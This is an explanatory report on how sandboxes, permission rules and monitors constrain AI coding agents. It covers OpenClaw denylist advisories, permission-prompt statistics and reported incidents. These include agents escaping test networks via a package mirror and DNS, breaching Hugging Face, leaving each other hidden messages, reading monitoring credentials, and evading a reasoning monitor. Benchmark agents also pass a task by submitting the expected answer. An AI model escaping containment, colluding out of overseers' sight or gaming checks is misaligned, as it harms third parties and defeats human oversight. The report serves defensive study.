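On 13 July, *CVE-2026-62199* (2026), from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, described interpreter start-up variables that the filter could miss. On 17 July, OSV's *CVE-2026-62203* (2026) described the same problem for rustup, the installer for the Rust programming language. Version 2026.6.6 fixed both problems, and these appear to be the latest entries in the series as of October 2026.

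The rules repeatedly missed variables for the same tools. The advisories for 2026.3.7, 2026.3.28 and 2026.3.31 involved missing Git variables, and those for 2026.3.31, 2026.4.8 and 2026.6.6 involved missing variables for Rust's tools. Each fix covered the variables named in the report but omitted others for the same tool.

OSV's *GHSA-98ch-45wp-ch47* (2026) reports that, before version 2026.4.2, the code that recorded an approval interpreted variable names differently from the code that ran the command. Some names that Windows accepts could therefore be absent from what the user had approved. This is an enforcement fault rather than a missing name. It is like checking a file path before resolving its links, because the check and the action apply to different things.

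### Why the denylist stays incomplete

The filter is complete only if its denylist contains every environment variable name that can change what some program does. The author of any program can add such a name without telling anyone at OpenClaw, and a machine's owner adds more by installing a new language or build tool. The denylist grows only when someone notices that a name is missing.

Blocking a prefix helps with this, because it covers names a known tool may introduce later. It does not cover tools the maintainers have not considered, or variables whose names do not follow their tool's usual pattern. The entries for 2026.3.28, 2026.4.8, 2026.4.10, 2026.5.26 and 2026.6.6 include flaws filed under CWE-184, the standard category for "Incomplete List of Disallowed Inputs".

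With an allowlist, the maintainers have to check only the environment variables on the list. If a new tool introduces a dangerous variable, the filter drops it because it isn't listed. The maintainers may still have to revisit the list if a program gives a listed variable a new meaning, but they know which variables to watch.

An allowlist of names would still not have prevented every flaw in the series. `HOME` was one of the shell start-up variables in the March advisory, and any practical allowlist would include it. It was dangerous because a request could choose its value, so a safe rule also has to specify where the value comes from, as the strictest of the four inheritance designs does.

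### The case for keeping a denylist

OpenClaw runs on its users' own computers, with whatever tools they have installed. Those tools read variables that OpenClaw's maintainers don't know about. An allowlist would remove all of these until each user added the ones they needed, and the faults would be hard to trace because a missing variable often produces no error. A denylist causes few such problems because it removes only the variables it lists.

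The maintainers considered this drawback in version 2026.3.7, so they blocked the additional names only when a request supplied them and kept the existing treatment of variables inherited from the user's environment. Someone who had set up Git with a particular login helper could keep using it. OpenClaw's documentation describes a similar exception for pagers, the programs that show long output one screen at a time. A request may set the pager variables to `cat` or to nothing, and OpenClaw treats both as empty.

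The argument for a denylist is strongest for inherited variables, since the user who set them is already trusted. OpenClaw's advisories describe it as a local assistant under its user's control, whose authenticated operators and installed plugins count as trusted. The argument is much weaker for the sources in the 2026.5.26 advisory: a workspace's `.env` file, tool overrides and skill settings. GitLab's text calls these "lower-trust" sources. Commands rarely need arbitrary variables from them, so OpenClaw could apply an allowlist to these sources and keep the denylist for the user's own environment. This would cause fewer compatibility problems than an allowlist for everything, though skills that set their own variables would still need a way to declare them.

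OpenClaw does not appear to have made that change. Its documentation still says that commands on the host reject `PATH` and the variables that control library loading, which is how a denylist works. The July entries also describe a filter that missed names. The maintainers have improved the filter considerably. It now has a shared policy file, covers more routes, refuses malformed names and has tests for some earlier gaps, but it still lets unlisted names through by default.

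### What reports can show

An advisory establishes that particular versions of a product had a vulnerability and that the maintainers acknowledged it, but not that anyone exploited it against a real user or that the fix covered every related vulnerability.

The number of advisories is a poor measure of a product's safety, partly because it depends on who looked. A few people account for much of the OpenClaw series. The advisories for 2026.2.21 and 2026.3.7 both credit a reporter called tdjackey. Corgea credits a researcher at Tencent's Zhuque Lab with the report behind 2026.3.28, and Corgea's *OpenClaw* credits another researcher at the lab with the one behind 2026.4.10. If these people had chosen a different product, OpenClaw would have the same flaws but fewer advisories. Its code is also public, so anyone can compare the denylist with a tool's manual and report whatever is missing.

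A count based on advisories would also leave out some flaws and rule changes because of how vendors handle reports and document changes. As of version 2026.2.21, OpenClaw paid no bounties for reports and treated prompt injection as out of scope, so a researcher who found that a planted file could steer the assistant would have had little reason to report that finding by itself. Anthropic describes its three start-up flaws together in one account, and its documentation gives dates for other changes without saying what prompted them.

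Even for a single product, deciding what to count is hard. The table lists 11 advisories for seven releases, but the two for 2026.3.22 cite the same code change, as do the two for 2026.4.8. OSV's *GHSA-5mh4-3rv3-fpcf* is a withdrawn duplicate of an advisory for 2026.3.31, so a search that ignores its status counts one flaw twice. Counting only advisories also misses some gaps. On 17 March, *block JVM, Python, and .NET env injection vectors in host exec sandbox* (Demczuk, 2026) added five names that had been missing from the denylist, as those in the table had been, but the change refers to an ordinary issue rather than an advisory.

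Severity ratings depend on the consequences assumed. OSV rates one of the 2026.3.22 advisories at 7.5 under CVSS version 3, while Averlon gives the other a score of 9.7. Both advisories describe behavior before the same code change, but they assume different consequences. The maintainers rated the 2026.3.7 flaw as medium because an attacker would need to have permission to run commands already. That reasoning is fair for a person with such permission, but it applies less well to an agent, which has permission to run commands by design and may be following instructions from a file it has just read.

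A product may have few advisories because it is well built, because few people have studied it, or because its maker discloses few repairs, and readers can't tell which from the count. Developers can learn more from the repairs themselves. Anthropic changed the start-up order so that project settings can no longer act before the user has agreed, which removed the conditions for a whole group of flaws. Adding a name to OpenClaw's denylist removes one flaw but leaves the default unchanged. Even two entries in the series would be enough to show that the first repair had not closed the class.

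## Observation of agents in use: telemetry and incidents

Usage data and incident reports record what agents and their users did, whereas vulnerability reports describe what a flawed rule would let an agent do. Most of the usage data and incident reports come from Anthropic and OpenAI, which have published figures on permission prompts and long accounts of agents that reached systems they should not have.

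### What the 93% and 84% figures measure

Claude Code originally asked for permission before it wrote a file, ran most commands or used the network. Usage data showed that people approved about 93% of these prompts, which Anthropic links to prompt fatigue.

The 93% approval rate fits that explanation but doesn't prove it, because it doesn't separate harmless requests from harmful ones. If two out of 100 prompts would cause damage, a developer who approves 93 may have refused both or approved both. Most of a coding agent's requests are harmless, so even an attentive user would approve most of them. Experienced users auto-approve about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often while it works. Some of them seem to have switched from checking each step to watching the session as a whole.

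In October 2025, Anthropic reported that sandboxing had cut permission prompts by 84% in its internal use. Commands that stay within the sandbox's limits run without a prompt, so a developer who used to see 100 prompts would see about 16 and might read them more carefully. But fewer prompts don't necessarily mean better protection, because loosening the policy also reduces prompts. For example, Claude Code's default read rules allow a sandboxed command to open `~/.aws/credentials` without a prompt.

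Measuring security requires starting with actions known to be harmful and counting how many the control stops. According to Anthropic's figures, the classifier in auto mode misses about 17% of overeager actions and blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands.

### A harmful prompt from a trusted user

In the February 2026 exercise at Anthropic, the prompt that asked for the employee's AWS credentials came in an email that looked like an ordinary request from a colleague. Anthropic ran the prompt 25 times, and Claude sent out the credentials in 24 of those runs. That rate applies to one well-disguised prompt, and it does not show how often Claude follows malicious prompts in general or how many employees would have pasted this one.

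Anthropic's model-level defences are designed to detect actions that depart from what the user wants, so they had nothing to detect when the user made the request. Anthropic argues that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same. Training could make the model more cautious about requests that involve credentials, but developers also have good reasons to make them. Permission prompts would help little, because the attacker has deceived the person who answers them.

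Either a file rule that blocks `~/.aws` or a network rule that refuses unlisted hosts would have stopped this attack, and the shop project's settings contain both. The network rule needs `strictAllowlist`, because without it Claude Code could ask the deceived employee whether to allow the attacker's host. The file rule has to cover the built-in Read tool as well as shell commands. Stopping a prompt that asked for source code would have required the network rule, and stopping one that sent the credentials to an allowed host would have required the file rule.

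When staff shared the working prompt on Slack, someone pointed out that some of Anthropic's internal agents read Slack. The company then added a marker string to the thread to notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI measures its models' hacking ability with tests such as ExploitGym, in which an agent has to find and exploit flaws in software. It runs these tests without the safeguards of its released products, so safety depends heavily on the sandbox. Each run had its own container with no direct internet access. Agents got software packages from Artifactory, a package server that OpenAI hosted internally and that could itself reach the internet.

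In July 2026, agents exploited previously unknown flaws in Artifactory to get online. They then used exposed credentials and further flaws to enter the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for solutions to their test. According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

This was mainly a coverage gap, because the policy governed the containers, but the outside connections came from Artifactory, which ran elsewhere with its own network access. There was also a rule gap, because many workloads shared one Artifactory login, and agents that OpenAI intended to work alone could use it to leave one another messages without exploiting any flaw. A company whose coding agents use an internal package mirror takes a similar risk, because what the agents can reach depends partly on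 the mirror's network access.

OpenAI had several warnings before it understood what was happening.

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet | The significance was still not apparent to the leaders of the July response |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged network scanning | On-call staff advised that the evaluation could continue |
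| 5 July | After an Artifactory outage, responders found signs of an administrator-level compromise | OpenAI rebuilt the server and resumed evaluations on 7 July |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity | OpenAI stopped ExploitGym and linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day |

Hugging Face had announced the break-in on 16 July, three days before the last of these alerts. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the company had not yet understood what the early warnings meant for containment.

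In early July, OpenAI removed the shared login and blocked the routes it knew about, a repair similar to OpenClaw's additions to its denylist. But Artifactory still had a path to the internet, and agents were back online within two days of the rebuild. On 20 July, OpenAI first blocked all outbound traffic from the research containers, then removed Artifactory from that environment.

OpenAI's longer-term plan puts high-risk code in virtual machines behind two independent layers of network control and adds controls to stop workloads from changing their own network boundaries. It also expands automated monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions. The most severe alerts now page staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, by contrast, the evaluation kept running after an uncertain alert. OpenAI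 estimates that its new monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, though it made this estimate knowing what the agents had done.

The difficulty of the tasks contributed to the sandbox probing. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. Agents rarely gave up, and those that worked longer were more likely to probe the sandbox. A coding agent faces a milder form of this problem when an install keeps failing.

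### Anthropic's evaluations with an open connection

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes incidents in tests that were meant to run on a network without internet access. The prompt told Claude that it had no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environments. Claude models found real systems, attacked them as part of the exercise and gained access to three organisations. In one case, they reached a database holding several hundred rows of production data.

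The configuration in force permitted Claude's traffic, which makes this a rule gap rather than a bypass. Only the prompt stated the limit, and no mechanism enforced it.

Anthropic found the incidents by searching past runs, not through an alarm. It began searching 141,006 runs on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day, and had identified the three incidents by the next day, the earliest from April. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts that the first search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe.

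The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, objected in a letter to Anthropic that the review began only after OpenAI's disclosure and that nothing suggested Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The criticism seems fair. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it monitored some high-risk evaluations live but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It also admits that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

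Anthropic has since added a classifier that checks for attempts to escape a test environment and unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks such actions before they run, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved its high-risk internal tests to stronger isolation. It asked outside evaluators who test pre-release models with reduced safeguards to keep environments offline by default, verify the configuration before every evaluation and monitor runs live. Prompts should now state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a false claim that there is no internet can lead a model to treat real systems as simulated.

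When Anthropic tested its monitors on the incidents, the new live classifiers reliably caught them. A different monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the run, would have missed the incident involving Claude Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. A firewall that blocks the connection works regardless of the model's reasoning.

### OpenAI's DNS incident

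On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training exploited a configuration error to get out of an environment that the company intended to keep offline. It got past the restrictions through DNS, the system that translates host names into addresses. CircleID's *OpenAI Agent Bypasses Internet Restrictions Through DNS* reports that the agent communicated with an outside chatbot. This was an enforcement fault, since the policy forbade internet access and the filter failed to apply it. DNS can carry information out of a network even when a firewall blocks ordinary connections, so a sandbox has to control name lookups too. Claude Code's proxy checks a name against the allowlist before looking it up, which is safer than checking it afterwards.

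Detection was much faster than in July. According to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes. The automatic shutdown then failed open, so the model kept running for another two and a half hours. If the run had needed regular approval from the monitor to continue, it would have stopped once the monitor no longer gave that approval.

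OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for 11 days and had teams of agents attack its research environments. It had cut many connections after July but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* quotes the company as saying the agents found vulnerabilities in almost all of these services. In the statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI adds that it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, but this does not rule out a route that is harder to exploit.

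Training resumed on 1 October, after OpenAI patched software and tightened network restrictions. The company says it will train its frontier models without internet access until it considers its safeguards adequate. The September environment was also supposed to be offline, so how much this change helps depends on how many connected services remain and how well OpenAI has secured them.

On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reported several new vulnerabilities from a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched all the ones that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that they had not verified the fixes.

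### Monitoring an agent inside a virtual machine

Fast detection requires seeing what the agent is doing, which strong isolation can prevent. Many companies run endpoint detection and response software on employees' computers to watch processes for suspicious behaviour. Corporate security teams evaluating Claude Cowork asked why this software could not monitor activity inside it. Cowork runs in a virtual machine, which appears on the host as a single opaque process. Claude Code's sandbox provides weaker isolation, and its commands remain ordinary processes on the host that the same software can observe.

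Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs of Cowork activity after it happens, but acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring. The logs may also contain little sign of an attack. If a planted instruction leads an agent to send data through a permitted service, the log shows a successful, authorised request.

Cowork's local MCP servers originally ran inside the virtual machine, where they were harder for companies to audit and broke when the machine was updated. They now run on the host like other installed software, so the virtual machine no longer confines them.

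A monitor inside the virtual machine would restore visibility, but an agent that gained administrator rights there might be able to disable it. Monitoring tools can be targets even outside the sandbox. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents read a large store of secrets that included credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. Monitoring at the proxy and the mounted folders is safer, but it captures only what enters or leaves the virtual machine.

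### What the accounts leave out

Anthropic and OpenAI largely decide what to investigate and publish about their own systems. In late August, two outside researchers found more than 15,000 edits on a German-language programming wiki and traced them to OpenAI agents that had used the wiki as a message board. According to The Next Web, the activity dated from May, and OpenAI had known about it for weeks without disclosing it.

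In July, Anthropic said its incidents were closer to operational failures than to model failures, because Claude had repeatedly described the real systems as simulated. It revised this explanation after rerunning parts of the transcripts with altered evidence, concluding that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. METR has agreed to investigate independently, with access to transcripts and employees for an initial eight weeks.

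None of these accounts gives a failure rate for sandboxes. Anthropic's first three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed, or about one in 23,500, but that total may include many runs in which the connection was properly closed. A more useful rate would be the share of runs with an open connection in which Claude attacked a real system. OpenAI describes the runs that went wrong but does not say how many comparable runs had no incident.

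The July incidents also happened in unusual settings. The agents had instructions to break into something, lacked the safeguards of released products and, at OpenAI, sometimes had far more time to reason than customers' agents get. When OpenAI reran ExploitGym in preliminary experiments with the system prompt and surrounding software of its released products, the agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall to less than 1% of the earlier level. Anthropic found that auto mode's classifiers would have blocked two of the three incidents it disclosed in July.

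These tests lacked some dangers of ordinary use, such as a developer's working credentials and instructions planted by outsiders. The February exercise was closer to those conditions, and the agent sent the credentials out without needing a flaw in a sandbox.

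## Experiments: what strict and task-specific policies cost

The incident accounts show what agents did when a boundary was open, but not how much useful work a strict boundary would prevent. Measuring that requires running the same agents on the same tasks under different policies. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) does this with a tool called Boundary-Bench.

### Three policies for the same tasks

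The experiment used Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks such as compiling a program, repairing a Git repository or setting up a web server. When an agent finishes a task or runs out of time, a test script checks the state of the machine. The researchers paired 12 models with agent programs and had each pairing attempt every task three times under each of three policies, for 9,612 scored trials.

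Each policy adds restrictions to the one before:

- *Control* has no restrictions. The agent runs as root, the account with full administrator rights, and can write anywhere and reach any host.
- *Non-root* makes the agent an ordinary user with no way to regain administrator rights. The network and file system otherwise stay open.
- *NIST-derived high*, named after a US catalogue of security controls, restricts network, files and privileges together.

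Under the strictest policy, all traffic goes through a proxy that allows only 205 domains. The researchers adapted the list from the defaults of Claude Code's web version and added no domains for particular tasks. System directories and most of the home directory are read-only, so the agent can write only to its working directories, temporary directories and caches. Programs the agent starts cannot gain further privileges. Before each run, probes confirm that the restrictions are active.

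The policy protects the machine against tampering but lets commands read any file, including `~/.aws/credentials`, as Claude Code's default rules do. It has no rules for environment variables.

### Fewer solved tasks and higher costs

The table shows the share of trials that succeeded under each policy and how much more each model cost to run under the strictest policy than under the control.

| Model | Agent program | Control | Non-root | Strictest | Rise in cost |
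|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 83.9% | 72.3% | 74.2% | 29% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Codex | 79.0% | 65.2% | 63.3% | 23% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Codex | 71.9% | 56.6% | 53.9% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Code | 73.4% | 60.3% | 55.1% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 74.9% | 62.9% | 63.3% | 33% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Claude Code | 79.0% | 65.9% | 67.8% | 19% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 77.5% | 68.2% | 65.2% | 35% |
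| Kimi K3 | Terminus-2 | 72.3% | 60.3% | 54.7% | 47% |
| GLM-5.2 | Terminus-2 | 73.4% | 59.6% | 55.8% | 31% |
| Qwen3.7 Max | Terminus-2 | 56.9% | 45.3% | 40.4% | 34% |
| MiniMax M3 | Terminus-2 | 59.6% | 46.8% | 44.2% | 36% |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok Build | 82.0% | 73.0% | 74.9% | 167% |

Under the strictest policy, success fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points and cost rose by 16.0% to 167.3% across all pairings of model and agent program. Grok 4.5 had the smallest drop in success but by far the largest rise in cost, while GPT-5.6 Luna had the smallest rise in cost and lost 18.0 points. The agent program also matters, since Grok 4.5 lost 7.1 points in Grok Build but 13.9 in Codex. Each task had only three trials, so small differences between pairings mean little.

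Most of the loss came from removing administrator rights. On average, the pairings succeeded in about 74% of trials under the control, 61% as an ordinary user and 59% under the strictest policy. An ordinary user already cannot write to system directories, so making them read-only changes little. Terminal-Bench gives each agent a disposable machine on which it is the administrator, whereas a coding agent on a laptop usually runs under the developer's own account. For that agent, the step from ordinary user to the strictest policy is a better guide to how much a sandbox would reduce success. But that step changed network, file and privilege rules together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

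Seven tasks were impossible under the strictest policy. Six require the agent to write to a read-only location, for example by installing a program in `/usr/local/bin`. The seventh requires a file from Hugging Face, which is not on the allowlist. Agents still "passed" that task in 13 trials by submitting the expected number, because the test script checked the answer but not whether the agent had obtained the data.

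For the other 82 tasks, the researchers showed that a solution exists under the policy. Agents solved 72.5% of these under the control, 66.9% when they ran as an ordinary user, and 65.1% under the strictest policy. Between the control and the strictest policy, timeouts rose from 12.0% to 16.4% of runs and wrong solutions from 12.8% to 15.5%, while runs where the agent gave up early rose only from 2.4% to 2.7%. Since timeouts make up about 59% of the additional failures, giving agents more time under a strict policy would probably recover some of the loss.

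To find out where the extra cost came from, Davidovich and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Luna 100 times per policy on each of two tasks. Success stayed near 84% on compiling a verified C compiler but fell from 90% to 29% on training an image classifier. The median cost roughly tripled on both. In almost every case, the agent had abandoned a blocked approach and built a replacement, for example by compiling a set of tools from source.

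Errors in the test scripts caused a few of the failures. In one task, agents had to build SQLite, a database program. They built it in their writable workspace, but the script checked only the administrator's search path, so it marked every trial as failed. When the researchers made the script check the workspace too, 80.6% of the trials passed. The figures in the table use the original scripts, so they slightly overstate the loss.

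### Predicting which tasks will suffer

Each Terminal-Bench task comes with a reference solution, a script known to solve it. The researchers ran all of these scripts under the strictest policy, and they still worked for 50 of the 82 solvable tasks. For the other 32, the researchers had to write a new solution that complied with the policy. Agents' results differed sharply between the two groups of tasks.

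| Reference solution under the strictest policy | Tasks | Success, control | Success, strictest | Cost relative to control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works unchanged | 50 | 73.8% | 71.8% | 1.14 times |
| Fails, but another solution exists | 32 | 70.3% | 54.5% | 2.59 times |

The 32 tasks accounted for 83.5% of the additional failures. Agents did about equally well on both groups in the control condition, so difficulty alone does not explain the gap.

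A development team can use the same method before giving an agent any work, by running its existing build, test and release scripts under the proposed policy. If a script breaks, agents are likely to be slower and less reliable at that job. For the shop project, the team would run `npm install` and the tests by hand with the file and network rules in force.

The reference solutions use 30 domains, 21 of which are not on the 205-domain allowlist, yet network rules alone made only one task impossible. For the others, the researchers rewrote the solutions to use equivalent files on permitted hosts. One rewritten solution downloads a language model's weights from Amazon's storage service instead of Hugging Face, because the allowlist includes `*.amazonaws.com`. That entry makes the policy easier to work under, but it also gives a hostile script somewhere to send data, because anyone can rent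 storage from Amazon.

### Which denials agents met

Under the strictest policy, 2,051 trials had complete logs, and about a third of these had at least one denied operation. Network denials occurred in 500 trials, privilege denials in 283 and file denials in 158.

Network denials made up 5,250 of the 5,800 denied operations. Trials that ran into the network limit averaged 10.5 such denials, and an estimated 62% of network denials were repeated attempts to reach a host that the proxy had already refused. Package installers retry failed downloads automatically, so many of these repeats may not have been the model's decision.

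The agents had no description of the policy and learned of it only through ordinary errors, such as an HTTP 403. Some products explain their refusals. With Claude Code's per-command host lists, for example, the agent learns which host the proxy refused. If clear messages prevent fruitless retries, Boundary-Bench overstates how much a policy hinders agents in such products, but the experiment didn't test this.

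All these results come from one benchmark and one setting for how much the models reason. The researchers work at Accomplish AI, which also paid for the model use and computing. The biggest limitation is that they ran no attacks. They measured the drawbacks of a strict policy but not whether it makes anyone safer, so the results can't show whether a looser policy would have protected just as well.

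### Rules that tighten while a program runs

Under the shop project's fixed policy, the tests can reach the npm registry even though only `npm install` needs it. Several research systems are designed to fit the rules more closely to each task.

*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a Linux sandbox that can withdraw permissions partway through a run. The developer writes fixed rules, most of which Landlock and seccomp enforce in the kernel. The developer can also add a callback, a function that Sandlock runs when a command attempts certain operations, such as starting a program or opening a connection. The callback doesn't involve an AI model.

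Suppose the agent installs packages and runs the tests in a single command. Sandlock could handle it as follows:

1. The command starts with access to the registry.
2. When it tries to start the test runner, the kernel pauses the system call and notifies Sandlock's supervisor, a process outside the sandbox.
3. The supervisor freezes every process that could change the call's arguments, then passes the arguments to the callback.
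4. The callback recognises the test runner and removes network access for the rest of the run.
5. The supervisor lets the test runner start.

The freeze ensures that the arguments the callback checks are the ones the kernel uses. If the supervisor can't freeze the processes, it refuses the call. The callback isn't given file paths, because a path could change after the check, so Landlock still enforces the file limits. Sandlock looks up each allowed host name once, at the start, and lets the command connect only to that address. This prevents DNS rebinding, which Codex's check only makes less likely, but it rules out wildcards.

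Hostile code can rename a tool to fool a callback that recognises programs by name. Wang and Zheng therefore use the name only as a cue to tighten the rules, and rely on the kernel and the host list for containment. The example would not restrict the package's post-install script either, because that script runs before the tests, while the registry is still open.

Sandlock can also split a job into stages with different permissions. One stage might read private data without network access, then pass its output to a second stage that has network access but cannot open the data files. A compromised first stage can still control what it passes on, and the developer has to decide how to divide the job sensibly.

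Sandlock adds about 5 milliseconds to a command's startup, and the total startup is about 44 times faster than with Docker. Under fixed rules, it did not measurably slow the Redis database. When the supervisor has to approve each network message, a round trip takes about 35 microseconds longer, which is far less time than a call to a language model takes. Wang and Zheng's ten tests of permitted and forbidden actions all gave the expected results. They report no agent tasks and no rate of wrong decisions, so their results don't show how often a callback would break legitimate work or tighten the rules too late.

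### Rules drafted from the user's request

Writing callbacks takes effort, and a developer may not know in advance what each task will need. *ClawGuard* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), an add-on for OpenClaw, has the agent's own model draft the rules. Before the agent uses any tool, the model reads the user's request and lists the hosts, paths and commands the task requires. It has not yet read any web pages or tool results, so text planted in them cannot influence the draft. The user can then edit and confirm the rules.

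For example, a user might ask an agent to summarize some blog posts and save the summary in `~/reports`. The drafted rules allow access to the blog's address and that folder, and forbid shell commands. If one of the posts tells the agent to send out the user's SSH key, ClawGuard blocks the resulting tool call because the task's rules forbid shell commands. Fixed baseline rules also protect `~/.ssh`, and neither the model nor the user can override them through the task's rules. When no rule covers a tool call, ClawGuard asks the user and blocks the call if nobody answers in time.

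Like Claude Code's permission rules, ClawGuard's rules apply to the text of a tool call, so they don't control which files a permitted script opens. Controlling that would still take an operating-system sandbox.

The researchers tested ClawGuard with five models. Modern models already resisted at least 92.8% of attacks hidden in web pages and local files, and ClawGuard raised this to between 99% and 100%. It helped more against instructions hidden in skills and in the descriptions of MCP tools. On a benchmark for skills, the share of attacks that failed, averaged over the models, rose from 57% to 87%. On two benchmarks for MCP tools, it rose from 62% to 90% and from 76% to 94%. GPT-5.4, one of the five models, also judged whether each attack had succeeded.

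On ordinary tasks, agents kept 87.4% of their original success rate when ClawGuard refused everything that needed approval, and 95.1% when it allowed up to three approvals per task. Success fell most on web tasks and least on coding tasks. Token use rose by about 5%. ClawGuard also refused all approvals in the attack tests, so 87.4% is the figure to compare with those results. Allowing approvals lets agents complete more tasks, but the protection then depends on people refusing harmful requests, and Claude Code users approved about 93% of approval prompts.

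Some of ClawGuard's remaining errors involve attacks that break no access rule. For instance, one malicious skill told the agent to give certain websites a high score without reviewing them, which requires no forbidden file or host. The other errors come from the model that writes the rules. On the benchmark for skills, 94% of attacks failed when GPT-5.4 ran both the agent and ClawGuard, but only 77% did with DeepSeek-V3.2. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern with suspicious skills from a public repository. They attribute it to weaker models drafting less precise rules and misjudging skills. Agents that run on weaker models need protection most, but they get less reliable rules unless a stronger model writes them.

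### A model that judges system calls

Joos and Pradel (2026), in *AgentBouncer*, put the model's judgement at the operating-system boundary. AgentBouncer pauses system calls that open files, start programs, use the network or manage processes, and decides on each before the kernel carries it out. A single coding task can produce tens of thousands of such calls, so it consults a model only when quicker checks give no answer:

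1. It looks for an earlier decision on the same request in the current run.
2. It checks a fixed profile of 60 permissions for things nearly every task needs, such as running system programs.
3. It checks whether the model has already approved everything under a folder or web address that contains the requested item.
4. If none of these applies, it sends the request to the model, along with the user's task, the current tool call and the agent's stated reason for it.

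The model checks whether the access is necessary for the task and whether it is safe. It blocks unsafe access even when the task requires it. The less obvious the need, the more clearly safe the access must be. For example, the model might let an agent add a line to `~/.bashrc`, a shell start-up file, when the task is to change the search path, but not when the task is to update a README. For network requests, a proxy decrypts the traffic so the model can check the full address and contents.

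The test combined 85 harmful goals with four ways of introducing them: instructions in the task description, a malicious tool, a planted script on the machine and a poisoned repository. The agent was fixing real software bugs during the test. The table compares AgentBouncer with two other defences and with a version of itself that refuses everything outside the fixed profile. AgentSpec applies hand-written rules to the text of tool calls. AgentSentinel has a model review actions after they happen and kills the process if the model finds harm.

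| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks solved, no attack | Harmless tool calls that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 71.5% | Not applicable |
| AgentSpec | 28.8% | 63.5% | 25.9% |
| AgentSentinel | 33.8% | 76.5% | 2.5% |
| AgentBouncer | 10.6% | 72.9% | 0.25% |
| AgentBouncer, fixed profile only | 0% | 8.2% | 13.9% |

AgentBouncer denied at least one operation in 3.4% of harmless tool calls, but few of those calls failed as a result. For example, many of the denials stopped `ls` from looking up user names, so it printed numbers instead. On average, the model made 7.8 of the roughly 28,000 decisions per task. The model's decisions added 47 seconds to a task that otherwise took a minute and raised its cost by $0.0036, or 38%. The delay matters less when the agent runs unattended than when a developer is waiting.

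Of the 340 attacks, 36 succeeded. Most consisted of a step that does not look harmful on its own, such as reading a file that might be sensitive. Five of the 20 attacks that tried to write malicious code to `~/.bashrc` succeeded because the model is shown which file a program wants to write, but not the text. Two attacks succeeded because of stored approvals. In one, a harmless command needed a file about the processor, and the model approved access to all of `/sys`, a directory of system information. The malicious tool later used that approval to read a different file there.

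Attackers can also plant text that the model judging the request will read, since both the agent's stated reason and the user's task may contain it. Attacks that used the task description succeeded 14.1% of the time, compared with 7.1% for the rest, although most of the successful ones weren't clearly harmful. The planted text in these tests tried to persuade the agent. An attacker who knew about AgentBouncer could instead aim the text at the judging model and refine the wording over many attempts. In Anthropic's figures, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded far more often when the attacker kept trying.

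### Fixed rules or a fallible judge

Joos and Pradel argue that nobody can write a fixed policy for open-ended coding work, because a policy loose enough for every task permits harm in some of them. They cite the last row of the table, where the fixed profile stopped every attack but left the agent able to solve only 8.2% of the tasks. But that profile is a poor example of a fixed policy, because it did not let the agent write to the repository it was supposed to repair, which any sensible project policy would allow. AgentSpec is not a much better example, since one of its rules refuses every use of Python. Boundary-Bench's strictest policy is closer to what a competent administrator might write, and under it agents solved 65.1% of the solvable tasks, compared with 72.5% without limits. However, Boundary-Bench included no attacks. Settling the question would require comparing a well-written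 project policy with a model's judgement on the same tasks and attacks, and none of these experiments does that.

The main advantage of fixed rules is that people can inspect and test them. A colleague can read the shop project's policy and work out that `~/.aws/credentials` is closed, and the answer will be the same tomorrow. A model's answers can vary with the surrounding text. In one of the attacks on AgentBouncer, the model allowed a program to read a particular configuration file in three of the four settings and refused in the fourth. AgentBouncer logs a reason for each decision, but users can read it only after the decision has been made. ClawGuard is more predictable because its model writes the task's access rules before the work begins and the user can read them.

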